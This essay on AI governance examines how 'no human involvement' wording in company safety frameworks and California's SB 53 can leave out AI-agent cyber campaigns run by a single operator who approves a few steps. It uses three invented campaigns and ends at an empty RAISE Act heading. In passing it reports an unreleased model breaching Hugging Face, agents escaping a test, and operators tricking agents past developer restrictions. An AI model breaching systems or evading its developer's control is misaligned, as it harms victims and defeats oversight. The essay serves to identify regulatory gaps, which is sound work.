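# Minimal human involvement as a gap in full-autonomy AI risk thresholds

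## Full-autonomy thresholds and the campaigns they can miss

A full-autonomy threshold is a provision in a company's safety rules or in a law that applies only if an AI system completes a harmful operation with no human involvement, or no meaningful human involvement. Companies and legislators use these thresholds to single out the gravest uses of AI. But one person can direct AI agents against many organisations while approving only a handful of steps, and because that person is involved, the threshold may not apply.

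### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Companies set these lines in frontier AI safety frameworks, documents that set out how a developer will test its most capable models for severe risks and what protections it will add as the risks grow. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

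Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the developer adds protections. To set a threshold, developers start from a threat model, which describes a plausible way the model could lead to a catastrophe, such as criminals automating attacks on critical infrastructure. They then work out what a model would have to be able to do to make that possible. They test their models against the threshold, typically before release but also during training and after release.

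The consequences of crossing a threshold depend on the framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two levels, both for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to such harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI's duties for that level begin during development, whether or not it plans a release, and the 2025 text called for halting further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

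Reaching the higher threshold has not prevented a model's release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack. In the preceding weeks, another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded to the two events by pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, isolating its research systems more strictly, and extending its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On September 1, the company confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later, it released the model broadly with added protections but kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a smaller group of users (*Safety overview*, 2026).

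Frameworks also change, so anyone judging whether a model has crossed a threshold needs the version in force at the time. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and in November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges safeguards by phase (research, internal use and external release). Anthropic made larger changes in February 2026. As Williams and Freund recount, it dropped language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and recast some of its commitments as recommendations to the whole industry. It also removed its references to cyber operations, which it had listed only as a capability under assessment. A developer may also keep a second document for its legal duties, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which takes its definitions of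 risk from Californian and EU law.

Developers handle misuse that no threshold covers through usage policies, which staff enforce by investigating and banning accounts. OpenAI moved persuasion into this category when it announced *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the company had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a later case, in which OpenAI banned the accounts of a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. The agency's operators typed some prompts by hand and left other conversations to an automated chatbot.

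A ban is a much narrower remedy than a threshold. It stops one set of accounts after the misuse has begun and leaves the model unchanged for everyone else. It may not even stop the people behind those accounts, since attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work, as OpenAI observed in the February 2026 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. A threshold applies to the model, so the safeguards it requires can be in place before anyone has misused that model. It therefore matters a good deal which of these rules applies to a large, mostly automated attack.

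### Agents, operators and the stages of an attack

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as running commands or using a website, instead of only producing text for a person to act on. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that an agent's failures can do harm before a human can intervene. Agents can also work in groups. In their example, a lead agent receives a request for a literature review and divides it among specialised subagents that work in parallel. The user writes one request however many subagents there are, and the same arrangement saves labour in an attack.

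Here, a campaign is a set of linked harmful actions against one or more targets, run by the same people for one purpose. The operator is the person who directs the agents in a campaign. A checkpoint is a point at which the agents wait for the operator to approve, choose or correct something. Some checkpoints shape what happens next, while others are nominal human involvement, a human step that is formally present but has no real influence on what the system does. An example is an operator approving every request without reading it.

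To say how much of an attack the agents carried out, one needs names for its parts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a simple division into four stages in *Common cyber attacks* (2016):

- Survey: the attacker gathers information about the target and looks for weaknesses.
- Delivery: the attacker gets into a position to exploit a weakness, for instance by sending an email with a malicious attachment.
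- Breach: the attacker exploits the weakness and gains some form of unauthorised access.
- Affect: the attacker does what the attack was for, such as stealing information, redirecting payments or disrupting the business. Widening the access gained in the breach also belongs here.

A persistent attacker may repeat these stages. An operation is end-to-end if it covers all four, from choosing or finding a way in to achieving the goal. The term is easy to confuse with autonomy, but it only describes which stages the operation covers. If agents do the work of every stage while a person approves each move to the next, the operation is end-to-end but not fully autonomous. A model can also act autonomously in just part of an attack, for example by finding and exploiting a software flaw without help.

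In early 2026, AI agents were still far from completing cyberattacks on their own. TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* summarised the cyber section of the International AI Safety Report, which found that AI could assist at several steps, but that agents left to run a long attack issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. By September, OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step".

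Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Its size depends on which other tools are used for comparison, and companies choose different ones. Among the frameworks that METR excerpts, Amazon's compares a model with public research and existing tools such as internet search, while OpenAI's lower threshold for biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021. A threshold based on uplift assumes a human user, so it can cover a campaign in which a person takes part. Human involvement excludes a campaign only where the threshold's text requires the absence of people.

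### Capability triggers and conduct triggers

Such a condition can be a capability trigger or a conduct trigger. A capability trigger concerns what a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. Most company thresholds are of this type, and those in OpenAI's framework describe what a system might help someone do or might do on its own. A conduct trigger concerns how a harmful act was carried out, including how much a human oversaw it. For example, SB 53, a California law on the largest AI developers, defines catastrophic risk partly in terms of cyberattacks that a model conducts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

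Suppose that a capability threshold is met when a model can attack without human help, and that investigators find a campaign in which an operator approved every stage. This does not tell them whether the model has crossed the threshold, because the threshold concerns what the agents could have done without the operator. The operator's presence reveals a limit of the model only if the agents would have failed alone. They may have, but the operator may equally have wanted to pick the victims personally, worried about detection, or used software that pauses for approval by default.

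If agents complete a campaign alone, the model was evidently able to do so, at least against those targets. But if a person took part, even by approving each step, the model may still meet the threshold, and someone has to test whether it does. OpenAI rated Astra without relying on a real campaign. As it explained in *Path to Astra*, it combined benchmarks with expert-led assessments. In one assessment, the model built a working exploit chain that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

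Under a conduct trigger, the same fact can lead to the opposite result. If the operator's approvals count as meaningful oversight, the rule does not cover the act, even if the model could have done everything alone and the victims lost just as much. This is odd because oversight normally protects people. A supervisor in a bank or hospital is there to stop the system from doing harm, whereas the operator of a criminal campaign is there to make sure it does. An operator might even take a campaign outside the rule by adding an approval step, though whether a nominal step would be enough depends on the rule's wording.

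It is still reasonable to care whether a human takes part in an attack, because people work slowly, need sleep, can lose their nerve and can be arrested. An attack that involves no people has none of these limits. The strength of this argument depends on how much one remaining person would limit an attack, which can partly be calculated.

### Three invented campaigns

Campaigns A, B and C are invented, with round numbers for easy comparison. All three have the same 100 targets and are assumed for now to do equal damage, so they differ only in how the work is divided.

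In campaign A, a person gives one instruction and agents do the rest. The human work comes to 1 hour in total.

In campaign B, agents also carry out every stage, but they stop at five checkpoints per target. One operator approves the start of each of the four stages and then reviews the final result. Each decision takes six minutes, so the operator spends half an hour per target and 50 hours on the campaign.

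In campaign C, the members of a team ask an AI model for advice and code but carry out the attacks themselves. They spend 40 hours on each target, or 4,000 hours in all.

The table's last column gives output per operator hour, which is the number of targets attacked (or, in other uses, breaches achieved) divided by the hours of human work the campaign took.

| Campaign | Human part | Human hours per target | Human hours in total | Targets per operator hour |
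| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | One instruction at the start | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| B | Five decisions per target | 0.5 | 50 | 2 |
| C | Most of the work, with AI help | 40 | 4,000 | 0.025 |

C takes 4,000 hours of human work, B takes 50 (1/80 as many), and A takes one. At 40 hours a week, C would occupy one person for 100 weeks, and B would occupy them for a week and a quarter. Going from C to B saves 3,950 hours, while going from B to A saves only 49. B is also plausible, since Bengio and colleagues record at least one real incident in which people intervened only at critical decision points.

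Even A begins with a person's instruction, so a full-autonomy threshold can cover it only if that instruction does not count as human involvement. OpenAI's Critical level allows for this exception, since a person may supply a high-level goal. A full-autonomy threshold cannot cover B, because B's operator keeps making decisions until the end.

A rule that applies only when no human is involved treats B like C, although B uses almost 99% less human labour. If the rule is a conduct trigger, the operator's 50 hours of decisions may keep B outside it. If the rule is a capability trigger, the model used in B may well have crossed the threshold, but the campaign does not prove it. An assessor who takes the operator's presence as proof that the model has not crossed it will leave the model without the safeguards it should have. In both cases, one person can attack at a scale that used to take a team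 without triggering the duties written for full autonomy. The practical damage depends on which other rules apply to B. A lower threshold based on uplift may require safeguards before release, while a usage policy may lead only to a banned account.

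## Reading company thresholds for a no-human condition

Most company thresholds are only a sentence or two long, and whether one covers campaign B can depend on where a phrase such as "without human intervention" stands in the sentence. Four questions help in reading them:

- Who acts? It may be a model alone, a model with tools, or a person whom the model helps.
- What must happen without a human? The condition may apply to a whole operation or only to one piece of it, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).
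- Does an "or" offer another way to cross the threshold? If so, a person's involvement may close one route and leave the other open.
- What must the company do once a model has crossed it? This shows how much a wrong verdict would cost.

Clauses also differ in what they test. An autonomy clause tests what AI does without people, so a no-human condition naturally belongs there. An uplift clause tests how much AI helps people, and an outcome clause tests for a result, such as damage or speed, regardless of who did the work. OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement include all three. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant (uplift). It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research agent (autonomy), or if for several months it brings a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took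 in 2024 (outcome).

All of these are capability triggers, so strictly speaking only a model can meet them. Here, a campaign "meets" a clause if it shows that the model behind it can do what the clause describes.

### The version of OpenAI's framework in force

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, still appears to be the current text. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the framework, but it does not appear to have issued a replacement by late November. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

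OpenAI's publications that autumn suggest the same. On September 1, the company restated the Critical cyber threshold in almost the same words as in 2025. Four weeks later, it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still has separate sections for High and Critical capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that both new models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

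The August announcement was mostly about monitoring, alignment and security during training. It did not mention the wording on human intervention, so a new version could well keep it.

### OpenAI's High level

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by "automating end-to-end cyber operations ..." or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. The definition does not say that the model must do this without human involvement.

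Campaign B meets this clause if its targets were reasonably well defended. Its agents carried out every stage, which is automation in the ordinary sense, just as a factory line with a supervisor is still automated. The clause's main condition is the removal of a bottleneck, and human labour is an obvious one. B reaches 80 times as many targets as C per hour of human work, so it meets this condition even if stopping five times per target means it is not automated end-to-end. B also closely fits OpenAI's description of the risk, which refers to "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks".

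Campaign C is harder to classify. A critical essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, takes High to require "automating" and warns that AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates anything. On that reading, C stays below High no matter how much the model helps. The word "including" suggests a wider reading, in which automation is only one example. C could then meet the clause if the model had removed some other bottleneck, such as a shortage of people who can write exploits. The wider reading seems better, but it doesn't specify how much help is enough. The figure of 40 hours per target can't settle this unless we also know how long the team would have needed without the model.

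Another part of the framework supports counting saved labour. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that existing tools did not already let the same kind of attacker cause it at the same scale and cost. Although OpenAI uses this criterion to choose categories and not to rate models, it treats a large fall in cost as a new risk even when a person remains involved.

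### OpenAI's Critical level

Critical has two alternative conditions, joined by a capitalised "OR". A model that meets either one has reached the level.

To meet the exploit clause, a model with tools must be able to find unknown flaws and develop working zero-day exploits for them, at all levels of severity and in many hardened, real-world critical systems, "without human intervention". Zero-day exploits attack flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

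Under the goal clause, the model must be able to devise and carry out new attack strategies end-to-end against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

#### What the exploit clause requires

The no-human condition in the exploit clause applies only to finding flaws and developing exploits, not to using them. A person can choose the victims, approve each break-in and collect the stolen data without affecting whether the model meets the condition. The same phrase covers much more in OpenAI's biological threshold, which requires a model connected to laboratory equipment to complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. A person who takes over partway through that cycle does affect whether the model meets the threshold.

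The operator approves the start of each stage, so the verdict on campaign B could depend on when the agents wrote the exploit. If the agents found an unknown flaw and wrote the exploit during the survey stage, no checkpoint came between the two. If they wrote it after delivery, the operator had approved two more stages in between. The model did the same work in both cases, and the operator had no more influence on it in the second.

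This odd result casts doubt on the idea that every approval is an intervention. "Intervention" could mean any human input after the start, only input that changes what the model does, or only input the model needed to succeed. The last meaning fits best because the clause concerns what a model *can* do. If the agents would have written the same exploit without the approval, they were able to do it without human intervention. A correction that got them past a point where they were stuck is different, because it may have supplied an ability the model lacked.

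OpenAI's summary of the clause is also looser than the clause. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it described the level as finding and exploiting unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step", and it repeated the phrase at the model's release. An operator who approves five steps per target does not guide each step, and perhaps guides none. The summary suggests that OpenAI would consider the clause met even if a person gave a few approvals, although an announcement does not change the framework.

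#### What the goal clause requires

The word "only" in the goal clause limits the human contribution to a high-level goal. Campaign A fits if its single instruction set a goal, such as stealing customer records from 100 named companies. If the person spent the hour writing a detailed plan of attack, the model received more than a goal, and Campaign A would not be evidence that the model could devise the strategy itself.

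As run, Campaign B does not meet the goal clause, because its operator kept making decisions after setting the goal. How much this matters depends on what those decisions contained. If the operator only answered "yes", the agents received permission but no information, and a model that needs only permission can probably act without it. An operator who rejected plans and chose between targets, however, contributed to the strategy. Telling which of these happened would require the campaign's record, and a test without the operator could then determine whether the model needed one.

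A lack of novelty, like human involvement, can keep a campaign below Critical. OpenAI requires the strategy to be new, and gives unknown flaws and new methods of controlling compromised machines as examples of novel operations. If campaign A used familiar methods against ordinary companies, it would meet neither the goal clause nor the exploit clause, even though no person took part after the first instruction. Removing the no-human wording would therefore not make every large automated campaign Critical.

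In biology, a model can also reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, which assumes that the expert takes part. Neither cyber clause covers a model that only enables one expert to do something equally new and destructive. OpenAI's reasons for the Critical cyber level mention catastrophe from "unilateral actors", so the company had lone attackers in mind, but the clauses cover them only when the model can do the work itself.

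#### Long-range autonomy

The framework also has a condition about human involvement in one of its research categories, which are areas that OpenAI studies but does not yet treat as full risk categories. This category, long-range autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough for a High-level harm such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". Campaign B does not show this ability, since its operator directs the agents throughout. Even Campaign A is a doubtful example, because an instruction to attack 100 companies is a kind of direction. The consequence of meeting the condition is modest. If the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that its developers or users did not intend.

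### What changes if campaign B counts only as High

If OpenAI treats a campaign like B as evidence that a model is High rather than Critical, the duties in the 2025 framework differ as follows.

| | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When safeguards must be ready | Against misuse, before external release; against misalignment, before large-scale internal use | During development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
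| Security of the model | Controls at the High standard | Controls at the Critical standard |
| Further development | May continue | Must halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |

Criminals can use a public model only after its release, and by then a High model must have safeguards against misuse. The High level therefore keeps the protection most relevant to a campaign like B. It does not require the halt, or safeguards against misuse during development, when staff could misuse the model. OpenAI must still have security controls while it develops a High model, but at a lower standard than for a Critical one.

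OpenAI's treatment of Astra gives some idea of how much stricter the higher standard is. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk a model out of its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had not rated Critical. Some of the improvement came from new training techniques that OpenAI might have used anyway, so it can't all be attributed to the rating.

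The no-human condition matters only in deciding whether a model is rated Critical, not after it has the rating. OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards must prevent malicious people from using it for end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, with no exception for people who approve the steps. The safeguards would therefore be meant to stop a campaign like B if it were run on Astra.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives a reason to worry less about such models. A company that serves a model over the internet can withdraw it, and small-scale misuse will probably happen and be discovered before large-scale misuse happens. Campaign B weakens this argument. Its operator needs little more than a working week for all 100 targets, so the company would have to notice the first breaches and act within days. The argument also does not apply once someone has stolen a model or a developer has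 released it for anyone to download.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, its document on legal duties, in May 2026. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer document applies the relevant parts of it to specific regulations. Much of the cyber wording is therefore the same in both documents, but some differences matter for B.

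OpenAI sorts cyber risk into three tiers. At tier 1, a model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with attacks that use known methods. At tier 2, it removes bottlenecks to scaling in the same ways as at High, and so gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Tier 3 repeats the exploit clause and the goal clause of Critical almost word for word.

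The reference to small organisations makes tier 2 an uplift clause, with automation as one way to provide uplift. B fits it well, except that its operator is one person, not an organisation. Excluding B for that reason would be unreasonable, since a model that gives one person the reach of a team provides more uplift than one that gives a small company the same reach. But the clause should have said "individuals or small organisations".

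According to the description, a campaign's tier depends on what the model contributed, so the examples beside each tier can mislead. The examples for tier 1, the lowest, include "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations". B is such a campaign, but it doesn't belong in tier 1 because the model did nearly all the work. Campaign C, whose members asked for advice and code, fits tier 1 better.

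The tier 3 examples are stricter than the description. They include sustained end-to-end operations "without human intervention", while the description applies that phrase only to finding flaws and developing exploits. Someone who relied on the examples would conclude that B falls outside tier 3 altogether because it has an operator. The description should take precedence, since examples illustrate a rule and do not normally narrow it.

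The tiers also have less definite consequences than the Preparedness Framework's levels. OpenAI promises to fit its safeguards to a model's capability and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it does not set fixed duties for each tier. The document mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, but in some cases it also covers internal use, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

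However, the newer document sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. The risks it addresses include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Whether campaign B meets the damage threshold depends largely on what counts as an incident. If the whole campaign counts as one, an average loss of just over $10 million per target is enough. If each breach is a separate incident, at least one has to cause more than $1 billion of damage.

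#### Autonomous crime as loss of control

A campaign of theft or extortion could fall under the document's loss of control category as well as cyber offence. OpenAI defines loss of control as risk from being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Campaign B falls outside this part of the definition, because agents that wait for approval five times per target are not acting autonomously. Campaign A is less clear. It falls inside if autonomous crime counts in its own right, but not if such crime counts only as an example of failing to direct a model, because A's agents did exactly what their operator wanted. The loss-of-control tiers do not resolve this, because they cover general ability, deception and evasion of monitoring, and do not mention crime. OpenAI also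 describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

This category fits autonomous crime by a model that turns to theft on its own initiative, but it fits poorly when agents follow instructions, as they do in all three campaigns. In practice, this leaves B to the cyber tiers, which define the risk to include automated discovery of flaws and the scaling of attacks, and do not require that no people be involved.

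### Other companies' cyber thresholds

Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety policies of this kind, and four more joined later, according to METR. The other companies' cyber thresholds depend less on the absence of people than OpenAI's Critical level does.

Amazon's framework is based on uplift, meaning material help to an attacker beyond public research and existing tools. Campaign B easily meets this test because its operator needs far less labour than C's team, which already had help from AI. Whether C meets it depends on how much the team gained from the model's advice.

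The cyber threshold in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 depends on both uplift and outcome. A model crosses it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. The operator's approvals are irrelevant here, but 100 breaches may or may not do enough damage to count as severe. The company's first version, from May 2024, had a separate threshold for fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. An assessor could have excluded B from that threshold by arguing that its operator's involvement made the automation less than full. A later version, since replaced, measured cost savings.

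Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 bases its thresholds on how much a model contributes to specific outcomes, such as the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company network that follows best security practice. A model that gives significant uplift towards such an outcome is High, and Meta will not release it. A model that would uniquely enable the outcome is Critical, and Meta will stop developing it if it cannot reduce the risk. "Automated" raises the same question as in OpenAI's High level, but a strict reading is less of a problem here because, even if B's approvals meant that the attack was not fully automated, the model would still have given significant uplift towards one that was.

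Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appears to have no cyber threshold as of version 3.4. Its thresholds, such as the one for automated AI research, do not concern attacks on other organisations. A campaign run on Claude instead falls under the company's usage policy, which forbids malicious hacking. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, with tiers for cyber offence. Campaign A triggers no more under the Responsible Scaling Policy than B does, because the policy lacks a cyber threshold and not because of a no-human condition. Removing a human from the campaign would therefore change nothing under that policy.

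### Verdicts on the three campaigns

Suppose that all three campaigns attacked hardened critical systems, used newly discovered flaws and followed a new strategy. Suppose also that their exploits were varied and numerous enough to meet the exploit clause. The verdicts in the table then differ only because of how people and AI divided the work.

"Not shown" means the campaign does not prove that the model meets the clause, although a test might. "Open" means the answer depends on how the wording is read or on a fact missing from the description.

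Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a reason to investigate, not to assume that it hasn't. OpenAI writes that, out of caution, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records that the company applied this standard to Astra in August 2026. By the same standard, a real campaign like B should lead the developer to treat the model as Critical until tests show otherwise.

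| Clause | Turns on | Campaign A | Campaign B | Campaign C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Uplift, with automation as an example | Met | Met | Open: is help short of automation enough? |
| OpenAI, Critical, exploit clause (also in tier 3) | Autonomy in finding flaws and developing exploits | Met | Open: does an approval count as intervention? | Not shown |
| OpenAI, Critical, goal clause (also in tier 3) | Autonomy in the whole attack | Met, if the instruction gave only a goal | Not shown: the operator kept making decisions | Not shown |
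| OpenAI, long-range autonomy | Autonomy over a long sequence of actions | Open: is one instruction "direction"? | Not shown | Not shown |
| OpenAI, tier 2 | Uplift to small organisations | Met, if one person counts | Met, if one person counts | Open: how much did the model help? |
| OpenAI, autonomous crime under loss of control | Autonomy | Open: do obedient agents count? | Not shown | Not shown |
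| Amazon | Uplift | Met | Met | Open: how much did the model help? |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Uplift and outcome | Open: was the harm severe? | Open: was the harm severe? | Open: how much help, and how severe? |
| Meta, High, February 2025 | Uplift towards a listed outcome | Met or exceeded | Met or exceeded | Open: was the uplift significant? |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No cyber threshold | No clause applies | No clause applies | No clause applies |

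## Reading laws for a no-human condition

California's and New York's AI laws define a kind of catastrophe rather than set capability thresholds. Developers must write policies about that catastrophe, assess their models for it and report it if it happens. The no-human condition is part of the definition, so it affects several of these duties, some far more than others.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people,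 or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- Weapons clause: it gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Conduct clause: it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
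- Control clause: it evades the control of its developer or user.

An incident has to cause enough harm and fit one of the clauses. A cyberattack that costs $2 billion is outside the definition if it fits none of them. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* lists the harm limits as if they were a fourth alternative, which would make the law much broader than it is.

The weapons clause covers a model that helps a person, so expert-level help with a biological virus can count as a catastrophic risk. The same help with a computer virus cannot, because the weapons clause does not cover cyberattacks and the conduct clause covers only a model that acts without a person. Neither clause therefore covers Campaign B. The control clause does not cover it either, because B's agents did what their user wanted. An operator may have tricked them into ignoring the developer's restrictions,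 but the clause applies only when the model itself evades the developer's control.

#### Which duties depend on the definition

Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they identify models capable of causing a catastrophe and how they reduce the risk. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

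These duties require the developer to consider what its model could foreseeably do, so the no-human condition weakens them less than it first appears to. Although the condition describes conduct, in a risk assessment it works much like a capability trigger. If the developer discovers campaign B, it has good evidence that the same model might run campaign A, so its next assessment should cover an unsupervised cyberattack even if B was supervised.

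The condition has its full effect on incident reporting, which covers events that have already happened. A developer of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. If B's operator exercised meaningful oversight, even enormous losses would not qualify. The other three kinds are unlikely to apply. Two of them, interference with a model's weights and loss of control, require death or bodily injury, which data theft seldom causes. The third requires a model to deceive its own developer.

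The definition also affects employees who raise concerns. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that a whistleblower who relies on catastrophic risk has to meet every part of the definition. An employee worried about supervised campaigns would have to argue that unsupervised ones are likely to follow, or that the company has broken the law in some other way.

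By excluding B, California mostly loses information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law does not require a developer to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk that it has found. Developers must follow their own frameworks, but they choose what to promise in them. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) similarly objects that companies must describe their precautions but need not prove that they work. If the definition included B, the state would therefore learn about the campaign, but that change would not by itself add a safeguard to the model.

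### Does a criminal's steering count as oversight?

SB 53 does not define "meaningful" or specify whose oversight matters. Because "no" applies to oversight, intervention and supervision alike, a meaningful amount of any one of them takes an attack outside the conduct clause. B's operator follows the agents' progress, approves each stage and can stop the campaign, and so arguably provides all three.

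The wording favours counting the operator. The clause refers to "human" oversight, without requiring that the human be law-abiding or work for the developer. The control clause that follows refers to the "developer or user", so the drafters could have specified particular people here too if they had wanted to. "Intervention" is also neutral about motive, so someone who tells the agents to skip one company and attack another has intervened.

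There are reasons to read the phrase more narrowly. Elsewhere, SB 53 requires large developers to manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", where "oversight" plainly means protective oversight. The California Legislature also listed AI-enabled hacking among the dangers of malicious use and malfunction that led it to act. If a hacker's own direction counts as oversight, the conduct clause excludes much of the malicious use the Legislature had in mind.

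The California Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, has also used the word in its protective sense. The Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (November 2026) announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing dangerous models "without proper oversight". But its title page cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, and the case concerns agents that escaped a test rather than agents that obeyed a criminal, so it may never reach the question that B raises.

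A court would probably count the operator's steering as "intervention", because the arguments from the law's purpose do not justify ignoring that word. This would not settle whether the steering was meaningful.

No court or regulator appears to have answered either question, and commentators have mostly not addressed them. Americans for Responsible Innovation summarises the clause as "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks". This suggests that the clause excludes an attack with an active operator, but the summary does not discuss that case. *More on SB 53*, a post critical of the bill in the newsletter Out of Control, lists "no meaningful human oversight" among the standards it considers vague. It objects that employees facing dismissal could exploit the vagueness.

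The closest thing to an official explanation is *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 2025 hearing. It justifies the clauses on the grounds that frontier models can operate with "minimal or no human prompting". The word "minimal" gives some support to reading the clauses as covering B, but the committee was describing the technology, not defining the phrase in the bill.

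### How California's wording narrowed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the predecessor of SB 53, passed in August 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. It had a separate clause for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The clause applied to a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" one attack or a series of them, and it had no condition about human involvement. B would have met this clause if its targets were critical infrastructure and the damage was large enough. C might have met it too, depending on how precise the model's advice was.

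For other crimes, SB 1047 did set a condition on human involvement, but it required only that the model act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Five short decisions per target would easily count as limited, so this clause could have covered B's attacks on ordinary companies. The June 2024 text was stricter and required the model to be "autonomously engaging" in the crime, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

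SB 53 itself began with a broad definition. According to the same committee's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the bill then covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", again with no condition on human involvement, and required "limited human intervention" only for other crimes. By early September, the bill had dropped "assist" and moved cyberattacks into the conduct clause that was later enacted. The committee's September analysis lists narrower definitions among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, but does not explain this one.

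Legislators replaced an earlier version of the clause that covered assistance, so a court is unlikely to interpret the enacted clause as covering assistance.

They also narrowed the rule on adding up harm. The July text counted damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have let an assessor add up the losses from all 100 of B's targets. The enacted law refers only to "a single incident", so a developer can argue, as with OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, that each breach is a separate incident. That would exclude even campaign A. For a campaign that spreads moderate losses over many victims, the incident limit may be a bigger obstacle than the human condition.

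### New York's RAISE Act

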